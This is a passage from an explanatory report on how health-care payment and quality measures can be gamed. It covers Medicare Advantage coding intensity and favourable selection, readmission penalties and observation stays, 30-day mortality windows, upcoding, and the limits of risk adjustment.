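| Has an extra diagnosis recorded (coding intensity) | $11,630 | $8,010 | $3,620 |

The second man may really have vascular disease. Accurate records can still lead to overpayment, because Medicare uses data from traditional Medicare to calculate the value of each diagnosis, and most doctors there are paid by the procedure and have little reason to list every condition.

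For example, suppose 100 people cost $6,000 each, plus $4,000 for each of the 20 who have a certain disease. Their doctors record the disease in only 10 of those 20. The 10 unrecorded cases raise the average cost of people without the diagnosis to $6,444, so Medicare pays $6,444 for anyone without the diagnosis and $10,000 for anyone with it. An insurer that covers the same 100 people and records all 20 cases, with no false diagnoses, receives about $715,600, which is 5% more than the $680,000 they cost.

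Insurers look for unrecorded conditions by checking members' prescriptions, since one for insulin, for instance, suggests diabetes. Some insurers pay doctors for each suspected diagnosis they confirm, and some own the doctors' practices. Insurers also arrange health assessments and search members' medical charts, which together account for about half of coding intensity, according to a MedPAC finding cited by Arnold Ventures (2026). Some insurers have also submitted fraudulent diagnoses, but the estimates below do not separate fraud from thorough recording.

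### The $76 billion estimate

In March 2026 MedPAC projected that Medicare would pay insurers $615 billion that year, 14% more than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare.

| | Share of traditional Medicare's cost | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Difference before selection and coding | −1% | −3 |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +57 |
| Coding intensity | +4% | +22 |
| Total | +14% | +76 |

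The first row compares payments to insurers with spending on people in traditional Medicare who have the same risk scores and live in the same counties. The other rows correct for ways risk scores can be misleading.

To estimate favourable selection, MedPAC starts with people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan. It compares their costs in the year before they switched with the costs of people who stayed, after adjusting for risk scores. No private insurer had yet managed the switchers' care or recorded their diagnoses, so neither can explain the difference. MedPAC then estimates how the difference changes over time, as people die or leave. Finally, it applies the result to private plan members who did not switch from traditional Medicare, allowing for when they joined, whether they died and whether they also qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low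 incomes. It estimates that in 2023, the latest year with data, private plan members would have cost traditional Medicare 9% less than predicted.

MedPAC estimates the effect of coding by comparing the risk scores of people in private plans and traditional Medicare who match on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference to coding. It expects insurers' scores to be about 10% too high in 2026. The law requires CMS to reduce them all by at least 5.9%, which leaves an excess of about 4%.

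If people in private plans are really sicker than others of the same age and sex, this method wrongly attributes their illness to coding. Laboratory tests offer some check on this. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues that found obesity and chronic kidney disease no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was more common. But in insurers' own submissions, obesity appeared 96% more often than in traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

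Much of the $76 billion pays for the extra benefits that attract members, rather than going to insurers as profit. Nor does the sum show that insurers are inefficient. MedPAC estimates that they can provide Medicare's standard benefits for 5% less than traditional Medicare, including administration and profit, and that their members' medical costs are 18% lower. Without correcting for selection and coding, the same bids would imply that insurers cut medical costs by 28%. Three recent studies found savings of only 12% to 16%, which supports a large correction, although two of them used small, unrepresentative samples.

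### Differences between insurers

Coding varies widely among insurers. In 2024, the average risk scores of the ten largest ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. CMS reduces everyone's scores by the same percentage, which penalizes insurers that record few diagnoses and leaves the most intensive coders with much of their gain. About 16% of members belonged to insurers that lost money from the combination of their coding and this reduction. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, a 2025 study of 193 insurers, put the extra revenue from coding in 2021 at $33 billion. AJMC (2025) reported that UnitedHealth Group received 42% of it and that Kaiser Permanente had lower risk scores than the industry average.

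MedPAC uses an example to show how coding affects competition between insurers that cover the same people for $900 a month. The first has an average risk score of 0.97 and receives a monthly rebate of $15 per member. The second records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and its rebate to $52. An insurer with a score of 0.97 and the highest quality rating would receive $49. An insurer can therefore fund more extra benefits, and attract more members, by searching charts for diagnoses than by providing excellent care.

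### The dispute over the estimates

CMS has never reduced risk scores by more than the legal minimum. In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), it rejected requests for a larger reduction, or for one that fell mainly on the most intensive coders. It said its analysis had found the minimum "sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns", but its reply gave no estimate of those differences. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, treats a similar decision the year before as a refutation of MedPAC, but CMS may have kept to the minimum for other reasons.

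Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare, and three co-authors applied the current risk model to 2022 data. They estimated that coding would have raised scores by 1.5 to 2 percentage points after the 5.9% reduction, according to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026). In a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, Buck contrasts this with MedPAC's earlier figure of 10% and concludes that MedPAC's method has major flaws (*MedPAC*, 2026).

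Most of that contrast comes from a change in the risk model. The USC Schaeffer Center points out that CMS and MedPAC agree on about 10% for 2022 under the model Medicare used at the time, and that the officials used MedPAC's own method. MedPAC's 4% is for 2026 and allows for growth in coding since 2022. The officials also assumed that insurers would not respond to the new model by recording different diagnoses, so Adler and colleagues think they probably overstated how much it would help. (One author of the USC Schaeffer Center's article, Paul Ginsburg, was MedPAC's vice-chair until 2022.)

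The estimates are sensitive to method and data, as the critics say. Buck cites a Healthcare Leadership Council report, which found that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayment for 2024. New data also led MedPAC to lower its overall estimate for 2025 from 20% to 17%.

The objection to the selection estimate is more serious, because selection accounts for most of the money and only about a third of members switched from traditional Medicare. Researchers at Humana, a large Medicare Advantage insurer, compared those who switched with other members by taking insurers' records of members' care and pricing that care at traditional Medicare's rates. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that favourable selection raised payments by 4.9% to 5.8% between 2020 and 2022. When the researchers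 tried to reproduce MedPAC's method, they got 8.2% to 8.8%.

Their approach has the advantage of looking directly at the other two-thirds of members. However, insurers' records can be incomplete, and Bozzi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in coding and in how insurers manage care could affect the comparison. MedPAC relies instead on two studies of people who chose a private plan as soon as they qualified for Medicare. Both found even stronger favourable selection than among switchers. One came from the data company Inovalon. In a separate study, supported by AHIP, Inovalon concluded that insurers attract unprofitable members, but that study followed only 10,287 people who had joined at about 65.

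Even the lower estimates imply substantial overpayment. Adding Humana's figure for selection and the CMS officials' figure for coding to MedPAC's first row would put payments about 5% to 7% above traditional Medicare's costs. The calculation is rough because the figures cover different years, but it suggests that the dispute is mainly about the size of the overpayment. None of these estimates shows how much of the selection insurers caused deliberately.

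### The new risk model and the 2026 decisions

CMS phased in the current risk model, V28, over three years starting in 2024. The model removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers could easily use to raise payments. One of the conditions it dropped was angina, which the most intensive coders had recorded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare's doctors. Under V28, CMS also pays the same amount for diabetes with and without complications, so insurers no longer gain by recording a more severe form.

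MedPAC estimates that in 2024 insurers' scores would have been 18% too high under the old model and 9% too high under the new one. The reduction was generally largest for the insurers that coded most intensively, but it varied even among insurers that started at similar levels. Three whose scores were almost 15% too high under the old model were 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% too high under the new one. Insurers lowered their bids in response, but average rebates still reached a record in 2026. When a diagnosis is removed from the model, Medicare pays nothing extra for members who really have the condition, and some of them may become hard cases.

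In April 2026 CMS decided to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which insurers submit without connecting them to a particular visit or treatment. From 2027 these diagnoses will raise a member's risk score only if the member has just moved from another insurer. CMS expects the change to lower payments by 1.53% (*2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2026). Fiedler (2026) notes that CMS seems to assume in this estimate that insurers will recover few of the lost diagnoses by other means. An insurer could, for instance, find the visit at which a doctor treated the condition and link the diagnosis to it.

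CMS had also proposed to recalculate the value of each diagnosis from costs in 2024 instead of 2019. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*, it dropped this proposal for 2027 to give insurers more time to adjust to V28, which some of them had blamed for cuts to the plans they offered. As a result, CMS expects payments to rise by 2.48% in 2027 instead of the 0.09% it first proposed. Neither figure includes a further 2.5% increase it expects from rising risk scores.

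## Changing definitions, time windows and classifications

A Medicare Advantage insurer receives more money for the same members if it records more diagnoses. Hospitals can similarly improve their measured results without any change in their patients or quality of care. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients with heart failure, and 22 of them are back in a hospital bed within 30 days, while a statistical model predicted 20.

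| | Returns counted | Returns expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 22 | 20 | 1.10 |
| Doctors classify three returns as "observation" | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Three patients return on day 31 instead of day 30 | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Clerks record more of the patients' other illnesses | 22 | 23 | 0.96 |

Each change makes a hospital that did worse than expected look better than expected. The first changes what counts as a return, the next changes whether the return falls inside the time limit, and the last moves patients into a higher-risk category, which raises the benchmark.

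The ratio falls when a hospital records illnesses its patients don't have, which is falsification. It also falls when doctors keep patients under observation, which may fully comply with the payment rules, and when clerks start recording real illnesses they used to leave out, which makes the records more accurate. It is therefore impossible to tell from the ratio alone which of these has happened.

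### Medicare's penalty for readmissions

Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often, under rules set out in CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. The rules cover unplanned readmissions within 30 days after a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, bypass surgery, or a planned hip or knee replacement. A hospital with too many can lose up to 3% of its basic payments for all inpatients in traditional Medicare, not just those with the listed conditions. Since the 2019 fiscal year, Medicare has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients on Medicaid.

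Most penalties are much smaller than the maximum. In fiscal 2026, 8.1% of hospitals faced a cut of 1% or more, 70.1% faced a smaller cut and the rest faced none, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital that receives $50 million a year in these payments would lose $250,000 at a 0.5% penalty and $1.5 million at the 3% maximum.

A return counts only if the hospital bills both the first stay and the second as inpatient admissions. Emergency visits after which the patient goes home do not count, and neither do observation stays, which Medicare pays for as outpatient care. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, point out that observation patients often stay on ordinary wards and receive care indistinguishable from that of inpatients. However, time under observation does not qualify them for Medicare coverage in a skilled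 nursing facility afterwards.

Nearly one in five rehospitalizations for the listed conditions is not counted because the first stay, the second or both were for observation. Return visits to the emergency department are not counted either. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* that 27% of 11,633 returns to a Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023 were emergency visits or observation stays.

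### Did observation stays replace readmissions?

Readmissions began to fall faster in April 2010, just after Congress passed the law that created the penalty. Zuckerman and co-workers (2016) examined whether hospitals had achieved this by keeping returning patients under observation instead of readmitting them. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Trends in Readmissions and Use of Observation Units* (2016) reports that they found no significant link between the growth of observation stays at a hospital and the fall in its readmissions. Readmissions for conditions the penalty did not cover also fell, from 15.3% to 13.1%.

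Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) challenged that conclusion in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a letter to the journal. They pointed out that readmissions for the penalized conditions had fallen by 3.7 percentage points while observation stays had risen by 2.1. If every additional observation stay had replaced a readmission, this would account for 57% of the fall. But the two national trends could also have separate causes.

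These figures cover only what happened after an inpatient stay. Hospitals were also classifying more first stays as observation, which removed those patients from the calculation. In *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (2022), Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues therefore counted observation stays both as first stays and as returns. Using 8.9 million hospital stays, they compared the 15 months before April 2010 with the period from October 2012 to 2015. The table gives the change in the 30-day readmission rate, in percentage points.

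| | Penalized conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation stays included | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

Counting observation stays removes more than half of the apparent improvement, and the remaining difference in improvement between penalized and other conditions is not statistically significant. The other conditions are an imperfect comparison, because a hospital that improved its discharge planning might have helped all its patients. But when Sabbatini and colleagues compared hospitals subject to the penalty with exempt ones, they found that readmissions had fallen more at the exempt hospitals.

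Some earlier studies overstated the improvement in readmission rates because Medicare began allowing hospitals to list 25 diagnoses on a claim instead of 9 in 2011. Patients then looked sicker, though the additional diagnoses may all have been accurate. Their expected readmission rates rose, so risk-adjusted rates fell. Sabbatini and colleagues cite research attributing half to two-thirds of the early decline to this change. They avoided the problem by using only the first nine diagnoses.

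Patients may have been returning to hospital at least as often as before. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, followed 3 million stays for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia from January 2012 to September 2015. Readmissions fell by about 1 per 100 discharges, but emergency visits and observation stays each rose by about 1 per 100, so total returns rose. The study began after the steepest fall in readmissions, so it does not show what happened in the first two years.

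### Whether the penalty was the motive

Sabbatini's team also tested whether the penalty had caused the growth in observation stays, and largely concluded that it had not. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) compared the penalized conditions with others that hospitals mostly treated as inpatient cases. The share of stays classed as observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% for the penalized conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for the others. After the penalties began, that share grew slightly faster for the penalized conditions, by 0.02 percentage points a month.

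Medicare's audits gave hospitals a stronger reason to use observation than the readmission penalties did. Auditors were refusing to pay for short inpatient stays that they thought hospitals should have billed as outpatient care. They identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, whereas the readmission penalties came to $521 million in fiscal 2022. The audits applied to every condition, which would explain why observation grew for all of them.

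Wright and colleagues add that reclassifying a stay can cut the hospital's payment for it by more than 75%, while the average penalty was only $217,000 in 2018. Reclassifying stays wholesale is therefore a poor way to save money, but a hospital close to its benchmark might still gain. If each reclassified stay cost the hospital $6,000, it could reclassify 36 stays for less than the average penalty. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, a study of the length of observation stays, also notes that some hospitals may have shifted patients more than others, and national averages could hide this.

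The two papers from Sabbatini's team are consistent with each other, because observation stays can make a fall in readmissions look larger than it was even if doctors classified every patient correctly and never thought about the penalty.

Medicare also calculates "Excess Days in Acute Care", which include time in emergency departments and under observation. But hospitals' payments depend on whether they report the required data, not on their results on this measure. Counting observation stays in the penalty itself would probably meet resistance. Sheehy and colleagues point out that hospitals would be penalized as if observation patients were inpatients while receiving the lower outpatient payment for them.

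### The dispute over deaths

Keeping a patient out of an inpatient bed could be dangerous if the patient needs one. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 7.9 million patients who left hospital alive. They divided the years from 2005 to 2015 into four 30-month periods, with two before the program's announcement, one between the announcement and the start of penalties, and one after that. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from each period to the next in the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge.

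| | Between the two earlier periods | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

Deaths after heart failure and pneumonia rose faster than before. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were failing to admit people who needed care. It persisted when the researchers left out patients in hospice care. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, said that if the program caused the increase, it could account for 10,000 additional deaths over five years.

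However, when researchers in the same study counted deaths within 45 days of the first admission, including those in hospital, they found no significant increase after the penalties began. Some patients who would previously have died in hospital may have died at home instead.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, reached a different conclusion from much the same population. They calculated monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 and found no significant change in the trend of deaths after discharge, either when the program was announced or when the penalties began. Deaths after heart failure had begun to rise in 2007, more than two years before the announcement.

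The choice of baseline may explain much of the disagreement over heart failure. Suppose the program had no effect, and the death rate was flat until October 2007 and then rose by 0.018 percentage points every month. The increases from each of Wadhera and colleagues' periods to the next would be 0.27, 0.54 and 0.54 points, very close to those they found. The first increase is smaller only because the rate was flat throughout the earliest period. Khera and colleagues' unadjusted rate rose about this fast, from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, although their adjusted rate rose more slowly.

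This explanation does not work for pneumonia, where the increases kept growing. Khera and colleagues' results also do not rule out that the program harmed patients with heart failure. Their estimate of the monthly rise went from 0.004 points before the announcement to 0.010 afterwards, and either chance or the program could explain the difference.

UCLA Health's *Federal policy to reduce re-hospitalizations is linked to increased mortality rates* describes a smaller study of 115,245 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals, which also found more deaths as readmissions fell. Khera and colleagues object that those hospitals had volunteered for a registry and may not have been typical. Harm from the policy remains plausible but unproven. National trends cannot show whether readmissions fell because care improved or because hospitals became stricter about whom to readmit. The economist Atul Gupta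 later tried to separate the two.

Pneumonia is also hard to track over time. Wadhera and colleagues note that hospitals were increasingly recording severely ill pneumonia patients under respiratory failure or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), readmissions after sepsis will also affect the penalty from fiscal 2030. This should reduce the incentive to record pneumonia patients under sepsis.

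### Before and after day 30

A patient who returns to hospital on day 29 is probably about as ill as one who returns on day 31, but only the first can count towards the penalty. In a study of heart-failure patients described by Wright and colleagues, hospitals that had escaped the penalty used significantly more observation stays just before day 30 than just after it. This is better evidence of deliberate classification than a national trend, because audits and medical progress should affect both sides of the cut-off equally. The difference does not show how many readmissions the hospitals avoided.

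A surgical team judged on deaths within 30 days of surgery has an incentive to keep a dying patient on life support until day 31. Bryan Maxwell and colleagues reported in 2014 that survival after heart surgery changed around the 30-day mark, which could mean some teams were doing this.

*Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* found no such pattern. It covered 1.7 million surgical patients at 158 American hospitals, each with at least 100 patients who had stayed 30 days or longer. No hospital had a statistically significant change in its death rate on days 31 to 35. Because the study tested so many hospitals, it used a very strict threshold for significance at each one and could have missed a few postponed deaths at a single hospital. But the survival curve for all patients combined also had no visible drop after day 30, so the practice is probably uncommon.

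Deaths after day 30 are not suspicious in themselves. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examined seven kinds of cancer operation in a national Japanese database. Depending on the operation, 39% to 53% of the deaths related to surgery happened within 30 days, and it took 120 to 150 days to capture 90% of them. A longer window would give a fuller picture and reduce the gain from delaying a death by a day or two, but it would also include more deaths that the surgeon could not have prevented.

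### Sicker patients on paper in New York

Soon after New York began collecting results for heart surgery, its bypass patients appeared to become much sicker. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures that Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld compiled from the state's register.

| Recorded condition | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
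| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain from poor blood supply) | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

The number of patients with kidney failure probably did not grow sevenfold in two years. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals were upcoding, or exaggerating their patients' illnesses, so that the state would predict more deaths. In the earlier example of New York's formula, a hospital with 12 deaths and 8 predicted had an adjusted death rate of 3%. If extra diagnoses raise the prediction to 10, the rate falls to 2.4%.

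Chassin and co-workers replied that the state had changed several definitions and that hospitals had recorded too few illnesses in 1989. Once the state corrected this, the figures stabilized. Their account explains the early jump at least as well as exaggeration does, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed. Hospitals gain an advantage by recording more illness than their rivals. If all of them increased their recording equally, none would gain much, because the state would recalculate the risk attached to each condition.

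Better record-keeping cannot explain some of the errors in the records. Hannan and colleagues found that risk factors had been inflated and that some patients who had died were missing from the hospital's submission. Auditors can detect missing patients by checking submitted cases against operating-room logs.

Severity is harder to check, because honest doctors can disagree about it. Massachusetts asks experts to review every angioplasty patient whom a hospital classifies as "compassionate use", an exceptionally high-risk category that includes people in a coma. In 2009 the experts accepted 91 of 128 submissions, or 71%. Hospitals may have misunderstood the definition in some of the rejected cases and tried to improve their scores in others.

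### Palliative care in English hospitals

A similar problem arose in England with patients near the end of life. The hospital standardized mortality ratio is a hospital's deaths divided by the number expected from its patients' characteristics, multiplied by 100. Recording that a patient is receiving palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, greatly raises the patient's predicted risk of death in this calculation.

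A hospital can therefore lower its ratio by recording palliative care for more of its dying patients, even if just as many people die. After national guidance on the palliative-care code changed in 2007, hospitals used the code much more often, some far more than others.

Many of those patients had been receiving palliative care all along, so recording it was an improvement. A hospital that sent a palliative-care nurse to more dying patients also helped them. But a patient may need palliative care because earlier treatment went badly, and adjusting for the code then excuses the hospital for its own mistake.

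The official Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, introduced in 2011, does not adjust for palliative care. Instead, the health service publishes alongside it the share of deaths with a palliative-care code. This removes the reward for using the code, but a hospital that cares for many dying people because there is no hospice nearby can look worse.

### Exit dates in job training

Time limits have produced similar behaviour outside medicine. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded local agencies across the United States to train people on low incomes. States gave agencies bonuses for meeting targets, including one for the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the program. An agency could wait up to 90 days after training ended before recording a trainee's exit.

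If a trainee already had a job, the agency did best to record the exit at once, before the trainee could lose it. If the trainee was unemployed, the agency could wait in the hope that they would find work. The annual target gave it another reason to choose when to record exits. Suppose an agency needs a 60% employment rate and has placed 70 of the 100 trainees who have left so far. It can record the exits of 16 unemployed trainees before the year ends and still meet the target, with 70 successes out of 116. Those 16 failures then can't hurt its chances of a bonus the following year.

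Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies timed exits in ways that raised their bonuses. The rules let an agency choose the exit date, so it could do this without falsifying employment records. Courty and Marschke also estimated that the practice made the training less effective, which suggests that managing the dates took staff time or other resources away from trainees.

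## Adjusting for risk and why selection survives it

Health departments and payers use patients' records to adjust benchmarks for risk, which is meant to protect professionals who take hard cases. This adjustment makes many hard cases worth taking but leaves others unprofitable. It can also give professionals new reasons to prefer one patient over another with the same diagnosis.

### From patient records to a ratio

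The analyst starts by choosing characteristics that hospitals record before treatment, such as age, heart function and whether the operation is an emergency. Complications of the operation do not belong on the list, because the surgeon may have caused them. The analyst then fits a model to the results of many past patients, usually a logistic regression, which amounts to

odds of death = baseline odds × *m₁* × *m₂* × …

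with a multiplier *m* for each risk factor the patient has. Suppose a patient with no risk factors has a 1% chance of dying, or odds of 1 to 99. If a weak heart multiplies the odds by 3 and an emergency multiplies them by 6, a patient with both has odds of 18 to 99, or about a 15% chance of dying.

Adding up the predicted chance of death for each of a surgeon's patients gives the expected number of deaths. The table shows a year of 100 operations.

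| Patients | Predicted chance of death | Expected deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with neither risk factor | 1% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 30 with a weak heart | 3% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 with a weak heart and an emergency | 15% | 1.5 | 3 |
| All 100 | | 3.0 | 5 |

The observed-to-expected ratio is 5 ÷ 3, or 1.67. This ratio was historically the most common way to compare hospitals and doctors, according to *The failure of four bootstrap procedures for estimating confidence intervals*. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* reports that California, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania published heart surgeons' death rates based on the ratio in 2015.

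A surgeon who has five deaths in a year when the model expects three has a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1.67. This is weak evidence that the surgeon is dangerous, because the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 3.89. A surgeon exactly as good as the model expects would have five or more deaths in about 18% of years.

Small hospitals have the same problem. In 2013 Ellenville Regional Hospital in New York treated 42 patients with pneumonia, and two died. The state's model had predicted a death rate of 2.06%, or less than one death. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* calculates that the hospital's adjusted rate was 10.65%, compared with 4.60% statewide, but the confidence interval ran from 1.29% to 38.45%.

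### The refused patient again

In the earlier example, a success was worth $10,000 to the surgeon, the fee exceeded the cost of operating by $800, and the benchmark was 90%. The surgeon refused a patient with an 80% chance of success because operating would have lost the surgeon $200 on average.

Suppose the health department now adds the patient's kidney disease to its model. Of the patients with this record, 60% have a 90% chance of success, 20% have an 80% chance, and 20% have a 75% chance because they are frail, which the record does not show. The benchmark for all of them is the average, 85%.

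| Patient's chance of success | Worth to the surgeon at a 90% benchmark | Worth at an 85% benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$800 | +$1,300 |
| 80% | −$200 | +$300 |
| 75% (frail) | −$700 | −$200 |

The adjustment has done some good, since the surgeon now accepts the patient with an 80% chance. But the frail patient is still worth −$200, so the surgeon still refuses. The healthiest patients with kidney disease have also become more attractive.

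If every surgeon refuses the frail patients, the next benchmark rises to 87.5%, and the patient with an 80% chance is then worth only $50.

### Missing facts, small numbers and altered records

Frailty is one of many things a surgeon may notice that a model leaves out. Shahian and colleagues point out that some risk factors are too rare to model, and that hospitals leave others blank too often for analysts to use them. A model with few risk factors takes less work and can perform almost as well overall, but it may underestimate the danger to patients with a rare and serious condition. Just a few such patients might worsen the score of a surgeon with a small caseload.

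Even a complete record would not remove the effect of chance. *Surgeon-specific differences in recurrence rates among patients undergoing burr hole evacuation* compared eight surgeons who drained blood from around the brain. One had no recurrences in 14 patients and another had three in 14, but their ratios of 0 and 2.02 were not statistically distinguishable from 1. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* considers a regulator who will accept only a 1 in 1,000 risk of wrongly flagging an average surgeon. That regulator could not act on a surgeon who does 50 pancreatic resections a year unless the surgeon's death rate was more than five times the average.

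The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which runs the main American heart-surgery register, withholds scores that are mostly noise. It generally requires at least half the variation in a measure to reflect real differences in performance. Its score for individual surgeons reaches 81%, but only because it counts complications as well as deaths and pools five kinds of operation over three years. Many surgeons and hospitals do too few operations to receive some of the society's scores.

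Agents also supply much of the data used to set their own benchmarks. Exaggerated records can hurt honest surgeons by reducing the model's allowance for patients who are really ill. Suppose 100 patients have severe heart failure and 10 of them die. If hospitals start using the same code for 100 patients with milder disease, 2 of whom die, the model will predict a 6% risk for everyone with the code. A surgeon who accepts a severe case then gets an allowance of 6% for a risk of 10%.

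Expert review can limit this. In 2009 Massachusetts let hospitals leave out angioplasty patients with extreme risks that its model did not cover, but reviewers accepted only 7 of the 26 cases they submitted. Other inputs can change treatment as well as records. For example, if a payer uses prescriptions as a sign of illness, doctors have a reason to prescribe more. *A Framework for the Design of Risk-Adjustment Models* suggests thresholds and restrictions on which prescriptions count. These would reduce the incentive but might make the model less accurate.

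### Surgeons who distrust the model

Shahian and colleagues consider distrust of risk-adjustment models the root cause of risk aversion in surgery. Surgeons believe the models do not allow enough for their sickest patients, but the evidence suggests this belief is often wrong. Of 44,918 bypass patients in New York between 1990 and 1992, 3,281 had a predicted risk of death of at least 7.5%. Nearly 16% of these high-risk patients died, compared with 2% of the others, but after adjustment the rates were 2.94% for the high-risk patients and 3.02% for the others. Leaving out the high-risk patients would not have significantly changed any hospital's adjusted rate.

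Brian Englum and colleagues found something similar among almost 495,000 US bypass patients between 2008 and 2010. The fifth of hospitals with the riskiest patients had 20% fewer deaths than expected. The researchers also combined each hospital's highest-risk patients from three years into one imaginary "nightmare year" and got similar results. In a comparable study of angioplasty, the hospitals with the riskiest patients had 9% fewer deaths than expected. Snyder and colleagues' study of kidney transplants was equally reassuring.

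The models may overstate the danger to very sick patients, or the hospitals that accept these patients may be unusually good. Either way, the studies include only patients whom someone agreed to treat. They are good evidence that surgeons need not fear a high predicted risk in itself, but they provide little evidence about frail patients whom every surgeon refused.

Adding a risk factor to the model may make doctors more willing to treat such patients. After Massachusetts began reporting angioplasty results in 2003, the share of procedures done on patients in shock fell from 2.28% to 1.29% in two years. In late 2005 the state added the "compassionate use" category to its model. Among patients with shock or a severe heart attack, only 96 fell into this category over the next two years, but about 70% of them died, and they accounted for more than a fifth of the group's deaths. By 2007 the share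 of procedures done on patients in shock had risen to 1.7%. Shahian and colleagues think this suggests doctors had become more willing to take high-risk cases. Without a comparison state, though, the rise is weak evidence that the new category was responsible.

### Why accuracy does not measure the incentive

Models that set payments for insurers predict costs instead of deaths. Researchers usually judge them by R², the share of the variation in people's costs that the model explains. Van de Ven and van Kleef (2024), in *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research*, object that much of this variation comes from accidents and new illnesses that nobody could have predicted. An insurer can select members only on the part that the insurer or the members can predict.

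Suppose one model explains 20% of the variation in a country where 22% is predictable, and another explains 30% in a country where 50% is predictable. The second model has the higher R² but leaves far more predictable variation for insurers to exploit. The predictable share is usually unknown. Estimates based on 1970s data put it at about 20% to 25%, but recent models explain 30% to 35%, and payments based on them can still be too low for the chronically ill.

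R² is also a poor guide to how much a particular improvement is worth. Because it squares each error, one person with an unexpected loss of €1 million counts as much as a million people with losses of €1,000. In a Dutch study by Van Barneveld and colleagues, raising R² by the first five percentage points reduced the average predictable profit or loss by 360 guilders a person, and raising it by the last five reduced it by 720. The researchers also compared two payment models and found that the one with the higher R² gave insurers more reason to select.

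### Cheap patients with expensive diagnoses

Before 2004, Medicare paid private insurers mainly based on members' age, sex and similar facts, which explained about 1% of the variation in costs. It then phased in a formula with 70 disease categories, which explained 11%. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, argue that this change could have increased overpayments, because costs vary more among sick people than among healthy ones. Their example has three equally common kinds of people, with amounts shown here in thousands of dollars.

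| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Overpayment when everyone brings 8 | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Overpayment when healthy people bring 5 and cancer patients 9.5 | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

Without adjustment, insurers profit most by attracting healthy people, and Medicare overpays by $3,000 for each. With adjustment, they profit most by attracting cancer patients in remission, and the overpayment rises to $3,500 each. Insurers may still earn less than they would without adjustment, because finding the cheapest cancer patients costs more than finding healthy people. Whether adjustment raises or lowers the overpayment depends on how widely costs vary within a diagnosis. If patients in remission cost $7,000 and other cancer patients cost $12,000, adjustment would reduce the overpayment to $2,500.

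To test this, Brown and colleagues used survey and claims data from 1994 to 2006 to compare people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed. After the change, switchers' risk scores rose relative to stayers', which closed about a third of the gap between them. But switchers' earlier costs also fell by about $1,200 relative to what their scores predicted, so insurers still attracted people who cost about $2,800 a year less than those who stayed. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that overpayments had fallen, and their estimates suggest a small rise, with a wide margin of error.

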